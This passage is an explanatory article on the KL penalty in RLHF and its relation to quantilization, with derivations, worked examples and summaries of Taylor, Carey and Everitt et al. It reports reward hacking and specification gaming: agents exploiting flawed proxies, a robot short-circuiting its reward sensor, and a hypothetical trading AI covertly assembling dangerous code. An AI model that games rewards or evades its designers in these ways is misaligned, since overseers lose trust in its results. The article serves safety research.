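# The origins of the KL penalty in RLHF and its relation to quantilization

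## What is the KL penalty in RLHF?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to score well on a reward learned from human judgments. Developers usually subtract a KL penalty from that reward, and this penalty grows as the model drifts away from its original version. It is named after the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. According to Lambert's *Regularization*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, the penalty is the most popular restraint of its kind and is used in most RLHF implementations as of 2026.

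### The training pipeline

Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The probability of a whole passage is the product of each token's probability given the text before it. Developers first pretrain the model on a very large body of text, adjusting its parameters so that it assigns high probability to that text. The model can then generate text by repeatedly sampling a token and appending it. So for any prompt x, the model defines a probability distribution over complete responses y, which is called a policy in reinforcement learning.

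A pretrained model imitates both the good and the bad in its training text. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a coding assistant, which should recognise common programming mistakes but write code like the better programmers in its training data. Most developers therefore begin with supervised training on good examples. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes this step for OpenAI's InstructGPT, which was trained on hired labellers' demonstrations for a set of about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model is the starting point for the rest of training, and a frozen copy of it serves as the reference policy, from which developers measure drift.

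Next comes the reward model. People find it hard to grade text consistently on a numerical scale, so labellers compare responses instead. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, for instance, showed labellers pairs of summaries of the same Reddit post and asked for the better one. A second network, usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, then learns to predict the choices. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that people prefer response y₁ to response y₂ is

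1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)))).

Here r(x,y) is the network's score for y as a response to x. Two responses with equal scores are predicted to be equally likely to be preferred. A response that scores 1 higher than another has about a 73 per cent chance of being preferred, and one that scores 5 higher has a chance of more than 99 per cent. Adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change these predictions, so developers fix the constant by convention.

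In the reinforcement learning step, the language model generates responses to another set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, most often proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. This step uses no new human labels, so the score is a proxy reward that stands in for human judgments. The reward model was trained on a limited number of comparisons, mostly between responses from the reference policy or models near it, and its scores can be badly wrong for other kinds of text. If training raises the score far enough, true quality begins to fall while the score keeps rising. This is called overoptimisation, and Ouyang and colleagues added a KL penalty expressly to mitigate it.

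Maximising reward alone causes a problem even when the reward is flawless. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that a policy which maximises only expected reward puts all its probability on the single best response, or divides it among several that tie, however good the other responses are. A language model that collapses in this way loses the variety that made it useful as a model of language.

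The KL penalty resembles quantilization, a 2015 proposal from AI safety theory for agents that optimise only to a limited degree. This resemblance raises the questions of whether the proposal influenced the penalty's adoption, its tuning or only its later justification, and whether the penalty gives the protection that quantilization is meant to provide.

### The penalised reward

Write π for the policy in training and ρ for the reference policy. The KL divergence from π to ρ, for a given prompt, is

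KL(π, ρ) = Σ π(y|x) log[π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)],

where the sum runs over all possible responses y. The fraction inside the logarithm is the density ratio: how many times likelier the response is under the new policy than under the reference policy. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A response that has become ten times likelier contributes log 10, or about 2.3 nats, weighted by how often it now occurs. One that has become half as likely contributes −0.69, similarly weighted. The total never falls below zero, and it equals zero only when the two policies agree on every response.

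The order of the two policies matters because the weights come from π. If the reference policy gives some response a tenth of the time and the new policy never gives it, that response adds nothing to the sum, though its probability has to move to other responses and may increase the penalty there. When the new policy often gives a response that the reference policy almost never would, both the weight and the logarithm are large. Lambert describes this direction, the "reverse" KL, as applying a heavy penalty where the new model puts substantial probability and the reference model puts little.

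Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, built the divergence into the reward itself. Their policy trains on

R(x,y) = r(x,y) − β log[π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)].

The first term is the reward model's score. The second is the logarithm of the density ratio for this one response, multiplied by the KL coefficient β, a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference policy. If β is 1, each nat lowers the reward by one unit. A response that the new policy gives less often than the reference policy has a negative logarithm, so it receives a bonus.

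No divergence appears in that formula, only a log ratio for a single response. The divergence appears on averaging. Reinforcement learning maximises the expected value of R over responses that the policy itself produces, and

E[R] = E[r] − β E[log(π/ρ)] = E[r] − β KL(π, ρ),

because the average of log(π/ρ) over draws from π is exactly the definition of the KL divergence. This is also what makes the penalty cheap. Nobody could carry out the sum over all responses, but nobody has to: the developer samples a response, computes its log-probability under both models and subtracts. Since the probability of a response is a product over tokens, its logarithm is a sum over tokens, and Ouyang and colleagues could charge the penalty token by token.

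### Likelihood and variety

The logarithm of a ratio is a difference, so the penalty splits in two:

−β log[π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)] = β log ρ(y|x) − β log π(y|x).

*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun et al., 2019) makes this split for a dialogue model. The first half rewards responses to which the reference policy assigns high probability, to keep the output realistic. The second half rewards responses to which the new policy assigns low probability. Its average is β times the policy's entropy, which is largest when probability is spread evenly across responses and zero when one response has all of it. Jaques and colleagues wanted this second reward because dialogue models tend to collapse into a few dull replies.

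An entropy bonus, already familiar in reinforcement learning, is not enough by itself for text, because entropy depends on how evenly a policy spreads its probability, not on which strings receive it. If each fluent sentence a policy writes were swapped for a different string of random tokens, the entropy would be unchanged. An entropy bonus amounts to a KL penalty whose reference policy treats all strings as equally likely. With the 50,257-token vocabulary that Ziegler and colleagues used, there are more than 10¹¹² strings of 24 tokens, and nearly all of them are nonsense. If the reward model gives some of that nonsense a high score, an entropy bonus encourages the policy to produce many varieties of it. Ziegler and colleagues got gibberish when they removed the KL penalty, with or without an entropy bonus.

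Using only the likelihood term is no better, because a policy that maximises r + β log ρ puts all its probability on the single response with the highest total.

### The optimal policy

With both halves in place, the best possible policy has an exact formula. Rafailov and colleagues and Lambert both derive it, and the argument takes only a few lines. Fix a prompt and drop x from the notation. The quantity to maximise is

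J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/ρ(y)].

Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / (ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β))].

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the denominator does not sum to 1. Let Z be its sum, Z = Σ ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β), and define

π_opt(y) = ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

which is a proper probability distribution. Substituting it gives

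J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π, π_opt).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π_opt. So π_opt is the unique optimum, and the maximum value of the objective is β log Z.

In words: take the reference policy, multiply the probability of each response by exp(r/β), and rescale so that the total is 1. Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayesian inference, with the reference policy as the prior belief and exp(r/β) as the weight of the evidence. The ratio between any two responses shows the trade most plainly, because Z cancels:

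π_opt(y₁)/π_opt(y₂) = [ρ(y₁)/ρ(y₂)] · exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β).

Reward has an exponential effect on probability. A reward advantage of 2.3β multiplies the odds by ten, and an advantage of 4.6β multiplies them by a hundred.

The derivation does not depend on where r comes from. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) applies the same formula to rewards from automatic checks, such as whether an answer to a mathematics problem is correct. However, developers need the penalty less when they train on such rewards. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert considers checkable rewards much less prone to overoptimisation and reports that several 2026 recipes for tool-using models, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, omit the penalty.

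In this formula, as β goes to infinity, r/β goes to zero for every response, the multiplier goes to 1, and the optimum returns to the reference policy. As β goes to zero, the probability concentrates on the response with the highest reward, and the policy approaches the collapsed one that Korbak and colleagues warn about. If several responses tie for the highest reward, they share the probability in proportion to ρ. For any positive β, the optimum excludes every response to which ρ gives probability zero. This excludes very little, because language models ordinarily give every string some probability, however tiny.

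Training only approximates π_opt. Z is a sum over every possible response, far too many to enumerate, which is one reason developers resort to reinforcement learning in the first place. Rafailov and colleagues found a way round this by turning the formula about:

r(x,y) = β log[π_opt(y|x)/ρ(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in any Bradley–Terry comparison. Developers can therefore fit the policy directly to human preferences, without a separate reward model. The KL penalty still appears in this method, as the ratio of the policy's probabilities to those of ρ.

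### Three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. The reference policy gives the common one with probability 0.90, the uncommon one with probability 0.099 and the rare one with probability 0.001. The reward model scores them 0, 1 and 5, and β is 1. Multiplying each probability by exp(r) gives 0.900, 0.269 and 0.148. These add up to Z = 1.318, and dividing by Z gives the optimal policy's probabilities, which are about 0.683, 0.204 and 0.113.

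The common response is still the most likely. Expected reward has risen from 0.10 to 0.77, at a KL divergence of about 0.49 nats. The rare response has become about 113 times likelier, going from one draw in a thousand to about one in nine. Its log ratio is 4.7 nats, nearly ten times the average, and it contributes 0.53 nats to the divergence. The uncommon response adds 0.15 nats, and the common response subtracts 0.19 because it has become less likely.

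The policy stops there because the penalised reward R is then the same for all three responses, about 0.28, so moving a little more probability from one to another gains nothing. R is 5 − 4.72 for the rare response and 0 + 0.28 for the common one. A policy that always gave the rare response would get the full reward of 5 but incur a penalty of log 1000, or 6.9, for a net result of −1.9. The unchanged reference policy would get 0.10.

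The same example shows why the penalty needs both the entropy bonus and the likelihood term. If the penalty were only the entropy bonus, the reference probabilities would have no effect, and the rare response would get about 98 per cent of the probability. The likelihood term alone would give all the probability to the common response, even though it has the lowest reward of the three.

Changing β moves the result a long way:

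| | Common (reward 0) | Uncommon (reward 1) | Rare (reward 5) | Expected reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.900 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0 |
| β = 2 | 0.837 | 0.152 | 0.011 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| β = 1 | 0.683 | 0.204 | 0.113 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.038 | 0.031 | 0.931 | 4.69 | 6.21 |
| β near 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6.91 |

As β falls from 2 to 0.5, the rare response goes from uncommon to nearly all of the output. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether its score of 5 is accurate. The response may be an excellent answer that the reference policy seldom produces, or nonsense that the reward model scores too highly. Apart from β, the formula depends only on r and ρ, so at β = 1 the response becomes 113 times more likely in either case.

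## What is quantilization, and what does it guarantee?

Quantilization is a rule for choosing actions when the measure of success may be badly wrong for some actions and nobody knows which ones. An agent that follows the rule, called a quantilizer, starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, and picks at random from the few per cent that score highest, instead of always taking the top-scoring action. Jessica Taylor proposed the rule in 2015 while she was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI.

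### Maximisers and mild optimization

Theorists often model an ideal agent as an expected utility maximiser. Its utility function assigns a number to every outcome, and it takes the action with the highest average utility. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced the workshop paper where Taylor set out quantilization, gives the example of a maximiser whose task is to win money on the stock market. Its utility function counts only profit, so if the most profitable plan would crash the market, the maximiser carries it out anyway.

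A human trader with the same instructions probably wouldn't cause such harm, because few plans that human traders think of could crash a market. The gap in the instructions starts to matter when a machine searches far beyond those plans. Designers could add a term for crashes, but they would also have to anticipate every other harm.

In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) describe a wider aim they call mild optimization, which means building systems that pursue a goal "without trying too hard". Rough versions already existed. Game developers limit how far ahead a computer chess player searches so that people have a chance against it, and engineers stop training a model early, before it fits the quirks of its data. Taylor and colleagues also consider regularisation, the family of methods that includes the KL penalty. They knew of no attempt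 to regularise a system against excessive optimisation, and they did not see how to do it without a way to measure optimisation.

An older idea is satisficing, which means accepting any action that is good enough, but an extreme action can also be good enough. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that must make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9 per cent probability. The first plan it considers might be to make as many paperclips as physically possible, which would meet the requirement. Building a maximiser to do the job might also meet it. Quantilization partly protects against such plans because a quantilizer rarely takes actions that are very improbable under its trusted distribution, however well they would work.

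### The definition

Write ρ(a) for the probability of action a under the trusted distribution, known as the base distribution. It plays the part that the reference policy plays in RLHF. Write U(a) for the expected utility of the action, and let q be a number greater than 0 and no greater than 1. Rank the actions from best to worst by U, then go down the ranking and add up their base probabilities until the total reaches q. A q-quantilizer samples from this top slice in proportion to ρ:

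- π(a) = ρ(a)/q if the whole of a fits inside the slice;
- π(a) = (q − B(a))/q if only part of a fits, where B(a) is the total base probability of all the better actions;
- π(a) = 0 for everything further down.

When several actions tie at the boundary, they share the remaining probability in proportion to ρ.

Suppose q is 0.1 and there are three actions, with base probabilities of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.85 from best to worst. The best action makes up half of the top 10% of base probability, and half of the second action's probability makes up the rest. The quantilizer therefore chooses each of these two actions half the time and never chooses the third.

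An action's utility determines its position in the ranking, but its base probability determines how much of the ranking it occupies. An action with a base probability of one in a billion occupies a billionth of the ranking, however high its utility. A 0.01-quantilizer takes that action with a probability of at most one in ten million.

With q = 1, the slice contains everything, so π equals ρ and the agent imitates the base distribution. With q = 0.5, the agent samples from the better half of the base distribution. As q approaches 0, the slice shrinks to the single best action, and the agent becomes a maximiser over the actions that ρ gives nonzero probability.

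### The bound on hidden costs

Suppose each action also has a cost c(a), a harm that U leaves out. The designers know only that costs are never negative. Taylor first shows that a q-quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of sampling from the base distribution.

The proof begins with a cap on every action's probability:

π(a) ≤ ρ(a)/q.

Actions wholly inside the slice sit exactly at the cap, and actions outside it have probability zero. At the boundary, q − B(a) is the part of the action that fits, so it cannot be larger than ρ(a). In other words, no action's density ratio exceeds 1/q. Now multiply both sides by c(a), which preserves the inequality because c(a) is not negative, and add up over all actions:

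Σ π(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ ρ(a) c(a).

The expected cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is therefore at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and that of a 0.01-quantilizer is at most 100 times. This bound holds even if the agent knows nothing about c.

Suppose a human trader is equally likely to choose any of 1,000 plans, and exactly one of them causes a crash that does a billion dollars of damage. Imitating the trader has an expected cost of a million dollars. If the crash plan is also the most profitable, a maximiser always chooses it, at a cost of a billion dollars. A 0.01-quantilizer picks at random from the ten most profitable plans, so it chooses the crash plan one time in ten. Its expected cost is 100 million dollars, which is 100 times the trader's and the most the bound allows. If the crash plan ranked eleventh or lower, the quantilizer would never choose it.

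### Why no policy does better

Taylor's second result is that the q-quantilizer has the highest expected utility of all policies that limit hidden costs equally well. These are the policies whose expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution for every possible cost function.

We first show that all such policies obey the cap. Suppose a policy π gives some action a* a probability greater than ρ(a*)/q. Consider the cost function that assigns 1 to a* and 0 to every other action. The expected cost is ρ(a*) under the base distribution and π(a*) under π, which is more than 1/q times as much, so π violates the constraint. Since the previous proof derived the constraint from the cap, the two are equivalent.

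The remaining problem is to maximise expected utility, Σ π(a) U(a), when each π(a) is capped at ρ(a)/q and the total probability is 1. If a policy gives some probability to a worse action while a better one is below its cap, moving a little of that probability to the better action raises expected utility without breaking a cap. The optimal policy is therefore the q-quantilizer, which gives the best action as much probability as its cap allows, then does the same for the next best, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1.

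The argument depends on the guarantee holding for every cost function, including an adversarial one that puts all the harm on the action the policy favours most. A designer who knew that certain actions were harmless could get more utility by letting the agent take them more often. Quantilization is the best rule for someone who knows nothing about the hidden costs except their average under the base distribution.

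Taylor also connected the result to Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when people use it for control. Suppose a proxy g estimates the true value f of each action, and the average size of its error under the base distribution is at most k. In the worst case g is never too low, so every error is an overestimate and acts as a hidden cost. The agent's true expected value is then at least

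E[g] − k/q,

with the average of g taken over the quantilizer's own choices. Lowering q raises the first term and makes the second worse. If the proxy is spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the base distribution, for example, the top fraction q averages 1 − q/2. The guarantee is 1 − q/2 − k/q, which is highest at q = √(2k). An average error of 0.005 gives q = 0.1 and a guaranteed value of 0.90, compared with 0.495 for imitation. With an error of 0.125, the best q rises to 0.5 and the guarantee falls to 0.50. The worse the proxy, the less an agent should select on it.

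### Repeated decisions

The bound applies to a single decision. An agent that makes many decisions can quantilize each one separately or the whole sequence at once, and Taylor showed with a small example that the results differ.

Suppose an agent plays two games. In each, it names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that much utility, and the base distribution is uniform. If the agent quantilizes each game separately at 12.5 per cent, both numbers fall between 0.875 and 1, so the pair lies in a corner that covers 1/64 of the square of possible pairs. If it quantilizes the pair jointly at 12.5 per cent, it samples from all pairs that add up to at least 1.5, a triangle that covers 1/8 of the square. If all the hidden cost lies in the small corner, separate quantilization lands there every time and multiplies the expected cost by 64. Joint quantilization lands there one time in eight and multiplies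 the expected cost by 8, the most the bound allows.

Separate quantilization allows higher costs than joint quantilization, but it also achieves a higher average total utility, 1.875 against 1.667. If the agent instead widened each separate slice to about 35 per cent, which limits the cost increase to the joint version's factor of 8, it would average only 1.646. These factors multiply with each additional game, so twenty separate decisions at q = 0.1 allow hidden costs to grow by a factor of 10²⁰.

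Quantilizing each game separately would be acceptable if the total cost were the sum of a cost for each game, because each game's expected cost, and therefore the total, would grow by at most a factor of 1/q. Taylor warned against relying on this assumption and gave an example in which nearly all the harm comes from correlations between choices. An AI system buys or sells one share of Google every minute, and its base distribution is a fair coin. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million decisions it runs the file as a program. Suppose the AI system chooses its trades so that the file contains the source code of a dangerous superintelligence. Each decision had a probability of one half under the base distribution, so the additive assumption implies that the system is at most twice as costly as a coin, even though a coin would produce a particular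 100,000-bit program with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰.

Separate quantilization would not itself write such a program, but the example shows that a policy can obey a cap of 2 on every single choice and still make a disastrous sequence almost certain. Joint quantilization prevents this, but it requires the agent to rank entire sequences. In *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, Kosoy (2018) proves that an algorithm can find the exact optimum in polynomial time if the agent moves among finitely many states and discounts later rewards by a constant factor per step. Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Kosoy assumes that the hidden cost is a sum of penalties on the reward at each step, so the result covers the additive case but not the share trader's.

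### Finding a safe base distribution

Every guarantee so far is relative to the base distribution. Taylor and colleagues consider choosing this distribution the main problem with quantilizers. A random draw from it must be safe, and a random draw from its top 1 per cent must have a good chance of solving the task. These requirements conflict for hard tasks, because a distribution of ordinary human attempts may contain almost no solutions.

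One candidate is a machine learning model of what people do. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an online essay that develops this suggestion from Taylor's paper, proposes prompting a language model to describe how a good person would accomplish the task, drawing many descriptions and keeping the best. This is best-of-n, a close relative of quantilization. The essay argues that a single draw is about as safe as a person but only about as capable, and that selecting harder, or asking for an unusually able person, can produce answers from parts of the distribution that nobody has reason to trust, where the model might be imitating a deceptive AI system. Selection also takes a lot of computation, since a 0.001-quantilizer needs about a thousand draws for each answer, and halving q doubles that number.

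A reader replying beneath the essay disputes the comparison, arguing that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that search without any generative model, not safer than the generative model itself. That seems right, but it means safety depends mostly on the base distribution. Very accurate imitation creates a different problem, because if a model predicts with near certainty what a person will do, the base distribution puts almost all its probability on one action and leaves little to select from.

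Some base distributions already have a high expected cost. If human traders had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, a 0.001-quantilizer might have a one-in-a-thousand chance. In a subtler version of the problem, which Taylor raised, ordinary actions may have enormous distant consequences, good and bad, that roughly cancel on average. A quantilizer could preserve or multiply the bad consequences without preserving the good ones, because the guarantee limits expected costs but doesn't protect unmeasured benefits.

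### When imitation or maximisation does better

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, includes those unmeasured benefits in the analysis. In Carey's setting, the true reward is the sum of an explicit part, which the agent knows, and a hidden part, which may be positive or negative. Human demonstrations supply the base distribution, and the hidden part averages at least −k over them, because a teacher may forget to write down a requirement but will mostly respect it in practice. Which strategy has the best guarantee depends on how positive and how negative the hidden part can be.

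In Taylor's setting, where hidden rewards can be arbitrarily bad but never positive, some quantilizer is best. Carey extends this result to hidden rewards with any fixed upper limit.

Now suppose that they can be arbitrarily good but never worse than −c. A maximiser guarantees the highest explicit reward minus c, while imitation guarantees the average explicit reward of the demonstrations minus k. No strategy can guarantee more than the better of these two. A quantilizer guarantees less because, in the worst case, every action it takes loses c and the compensating gains fall on the actions below its slice, which it never takes.

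If hidden rewards are unbounded in both directions, only exact imitation has any guarantee. Suppose the demonstrators choose between two actions equally often, and a policy chooses the first 60 per cent of the time. If the hidden reward is −1,000 for the first action and +1,000 for the second, the demonstrators average zero and the policy averages −200. Replacing 1,000 with a million lowers the policy's average to −200,000, and larger rewards increase the loss without limit.

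The choice therefore depends on whether unmeasured effects are mostly harmful. This is plausible for a narrow task where the designers have listed what they want and fear only side effects. It is much less plausible for an agent with broad influence, whose ordinary actions may have large unmeasured benefits. Carey also notes that some methods add an imitation bonus to the reward and then choose the single action with the highest total. When actions form a continuum, any single action has a base probability of zero, so there is no limit on its hidden loss.

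### Quantilizers in reinforcement learning

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna et al., 2017) adapted the idea to agents that learn from rewards. The agent sees an observed reward in every state, which differs from the true reward in a few corrupt states. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. A maximiser would stay in the shower. The paper's quantilising agent visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one at random and stays there. The base distribution is in effect uniform over states, and δ sets the cut-off in place of q.

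Let rewards run from 0 to 1, and let f be the fraction of states that are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues assume that good states are plentiful, so that at least a fraction 1 − δ of all states reach the threshold. In the worst case every corrupt state is on the agent's list and is truly worth 0. The chance of picking one is at most f/(1 − δ), and the agent's average true reward is at least

δ (1 − f/(1 − δ)).

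The best threshold is δ = 1 − √f, which guarantees a reward of (1 − √f)². If 0.1 per cent of states are corrupt, the agent loses at most about 0.06 reward per step compared with an agent that knows the true rewards. Under the same conditions, agents that maximise reward can lose nearly all of it.

They tested the agent on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, and one, two or four goal tiles were truly worth 0.9. Empty tiles gave 0.1. The comparison agents were Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action and mostly takes the best one, and a softmax version that randomises more among actions. Each agent had 100 runs of a million steps. These are the average true rewards:

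| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Q-learning got stuck on the corrupt tile, where its observed reward was about 0.92. The quantilising agent did far better with two or four goal tiles, earning close to the 0.60 and 0.72, respectively, that choosing uniformly at random among the high-reward tiles would earn on average. With one goal tile, such a choice would earn 0.45, but the agent earned less, and much less at δ = 0.8. The formula's recommended threshold is also 0.8 for a grid with one corrupt tile in 25, but the formula assumes that good states are plentiful, and most of this grid is empty. Results also varied widely between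 runs, as expected of an agent that commits to a single tile.

Randomness alone gives little protection, as the softmax agent's poor results illustrate. If a hundred actions lead to the corrupt state and one leads to a good state, an agent that randomises over actions nearly always ends up in the corrupt state, whereas one that randomises over the two states ends up there half the time. Sampling from the best policies can fail in the same way, because they may all get their reward from one corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues define a more general agent that avoids this by ensuring that its candidate policies get their reward from different states, but they describe it as unsuitable for practical use.

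Carey's experiments used human demonstrations and harder tasks. In each of three simulated games, the agent trained on a flawed proxy:

- In Mountain Car, a car in a valley should reach the finish on the right as fast as possible, but the proxy rewards it for being far to the right at each moment.
- In Hopper, a one-legged robot should travel forward without falling, but the proxy measures how far it leans forward at the ankle.
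- In Video Pinball, the proxy is the game's own score, and the true reward subtracts a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers to collect points indefinitely.

Carey had 901 recorded plays of Mountain Car, 3,835 of Hopper and 380 of Video Pinball. To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked the plays by proxy reward, kept the top fraction q and trained a network to copy them. Carey compared the quantilizer with a network that copied all the plays and a reinforcement learning agent that maximised the proxy reward.

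The reinforcement learning agents exploited the proxy in all three games. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. Quantilizers achieved a higher true reward than these agents in every game, but did not consistently beat plain imitation. The 0.01-quantilizer clearly beat imitation in Hopper, where it learned from only about 38 plays, but larger values of q brought little improvement. The quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in Mountain Car and Video Pinball. The claim in the paper's abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines is therefore too strong.

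The theory did not predict this pattern. Taylor's guarantee applies only in Video Pinball, because the hidden reward can be positive in the other two games, yet the quantilizers' clear success was in Hopper. Carey points to two sources of error that the theorems leave out: the quantilizers had only a sample of plays from the base distribution, and a network that copies the best plays only approximates the distribution it should follow. The network can make moves that no demonstrator made, and the cap of ρ(a)/q no longer holds for those moves.

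## How do a KL penalty and a quantilizer differ mathematically?

A KL penalty and a quantilizer both trade expected reward against closeness to a trusted distribution ρ, but they measure closeness differently. The KL penalty depends on the average logarithm of the density ratio π(y)/ρ(y), taken over the policy's own outputs. Quantilization limits the largest density ratio to 1/q. Written as constraints, the two problems are:

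- KL: maximise Σ π(y) r(y) subject to Σ π(y) log[π(y)/ρ(y)] ≤ K;
- quantilizer: maximise Σ π(y) r(y) subject to π(y)/ρ(y) ≤ 1/q for every y.

RLHF normally uses a penalty instead of a fixed limit K, but this makes little difference to the optimum. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives the same solution for both versions, which is ρ multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled. In the constrained version, β is set so that the KL divergence equals K. It therefore makes sense to compare a KL-penalised policy with a quantilizer that has the same divergence.

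KL divergence is the average log density ratio over the policy's outputs, so a policy that keeps every density ratio at or below 1/q has a KL divergence of at most log(1/q). But a policy with a small KL divergence can still make one output thousands of times more likely, as long as that output stays fairly uncommon.

### Equal divergence and equal ratios

The table below uses the earlier example of three responses to compare the KL optimum at β = 1 with two quantilizers. One quantilizer has the same KL divergence as that optimum, and the other has the same largest ratio. The last row shows a KL optimum with a much stronger penalty.

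| | Common (reward 0) | Uncommon (reward 1) | Rare (reward 5) | Expected reward | KL divergence (nats) | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.900 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0 | 1 |
| KL optimum, β = 1 | 0.683 | 0.204 | 0.113 | 0.77 | 0.49 | 113 |
| Quantilizer, q ≈ 0.204 | 0.509 | 0.486 | 0.005 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 4.9 |
| Quantilizer, q ≈ 0.009 | 0 | 0.887 | 0.113 | 1.45 | 2.48 | 113 |
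| KL optimum, β ≈ 3.06 | 0.863 | 0.132 | 0.005 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 4.9 |

At a divergence of 0.49 nats, the KL optimum gives the rare response 11 per cent of the time, compared with half a per cent for the quantilizer. The quantilizer raises the probabilities of the rare and uncommon responses by the same factor, because both lie wholly inside its slice. The KL optimum can raise the rare response's probability much further, so its expected reward is higher for the same divergence.

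Neither rule is better in general, since each is optimal under its own measure. If the designer cares about the largest ratio, the quantilizer does better. The KL optimum at β = 1 has a largest ratio of 113 and scores 0.77, while a quantilizer with the same largest ratio scores 1.45. When the largest ratio is 4.9, the quantilizer scores 0.51 and the KL optimum only 0.16. Taylor's optimality theorem, as Carey states it, gives the corresponding general result that when hidden costs are never negative, no policy has a better worst case than the quantilizer with the same largest ratio.

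A quantilizer uses only the ranking of responses by reward, so its probabilities would not change if the reward model scored the rare response at 10 instead of 5. The KL optimum also depends on the size of the scores. At β = 1, the same change would raise the rare response's probability from 11 per cent to 95 per cent. That increase is desirable if the response really is that much better, but harmful if the higher score is just a larger error.

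### Rényi divergence

The average log ratio and the largest log ratio belong to one family of measures, named after the mathematician Alfréd Rényi. The Rényi divergence of order α is

D_α(π, ρ) = [1/(α − 1)] log E[(π(y)/ρ(y))^(α−1)],

where the average is over outputs of π and α is positive and not equal to 1. A higher order gives more weight to large ratios. van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, show that the divergence never decreases as the order rises. Its limit as α approaches 1 is the KL divergence, and its limit as α goes to infinity is the logarithm of the largest density ratio.

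At β = 1, the KL optimum's Rényi divergences from the reference policy at orders 1, 2 and infinity are 0.49, 2.61 and 4.72 nats. For the quantilizer with the same KL divergence, they are 0.49, 0.99 and 1.59 nats. The two policies are equally close to the reference policy only at order 1.

Van Erven and Harremoës show that if π is ρ restricted to some set of outputs and rescaled, its Rényi divergence from ρ at every order is the negative logarithm of the set's probability under ρ. A quantilizer has this form when its slice ends exactly between two outputs. With q = 0.1, for instance, the slice consists of the uncommon and rare responses, and every order gives log 10, or 2.30 nats. When the boundary cuts through an output, as it does at q ≈ 0.204, only the infinite order gives log(1/q), and the KL divergence is smaller.

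Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, derive the best policy under a limit on the divergence of any order above 1. Unless the limit is loose enough to allow only top-scoring outputs, the policy is proportional to

ρ(y) · max(r(y) − t, 0)^(1/(α−1)),

where the limit determines the threshold t. At order 2 the exponent is 1, so an output's multiplier rises in a straight line with its reward above the threshold. As the order goes to infinity, the exponent goes to zero and all outputs above the threshold get the same multiplier, which is quantilization. As the order approaches 1, the exponent grows, the threshold recedes and the multiplier approaches the exponential in the KL formula. In the three-response example, the order-2 policy with a KL divergence of 0.49 nats gives the rare response a probability of 0.021,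 between the quantilizer's 0.005 and the KL optimum's 0.113.

### Taylor's post of April 2016

Taylor connected the two rules through this family a few months after the quantilization paper. Posting on 6 April as jessicata (2016), in *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective*, Taylor proposed that an agent choose its policy to maximise

E[r] − γ D_α(π, ρ),

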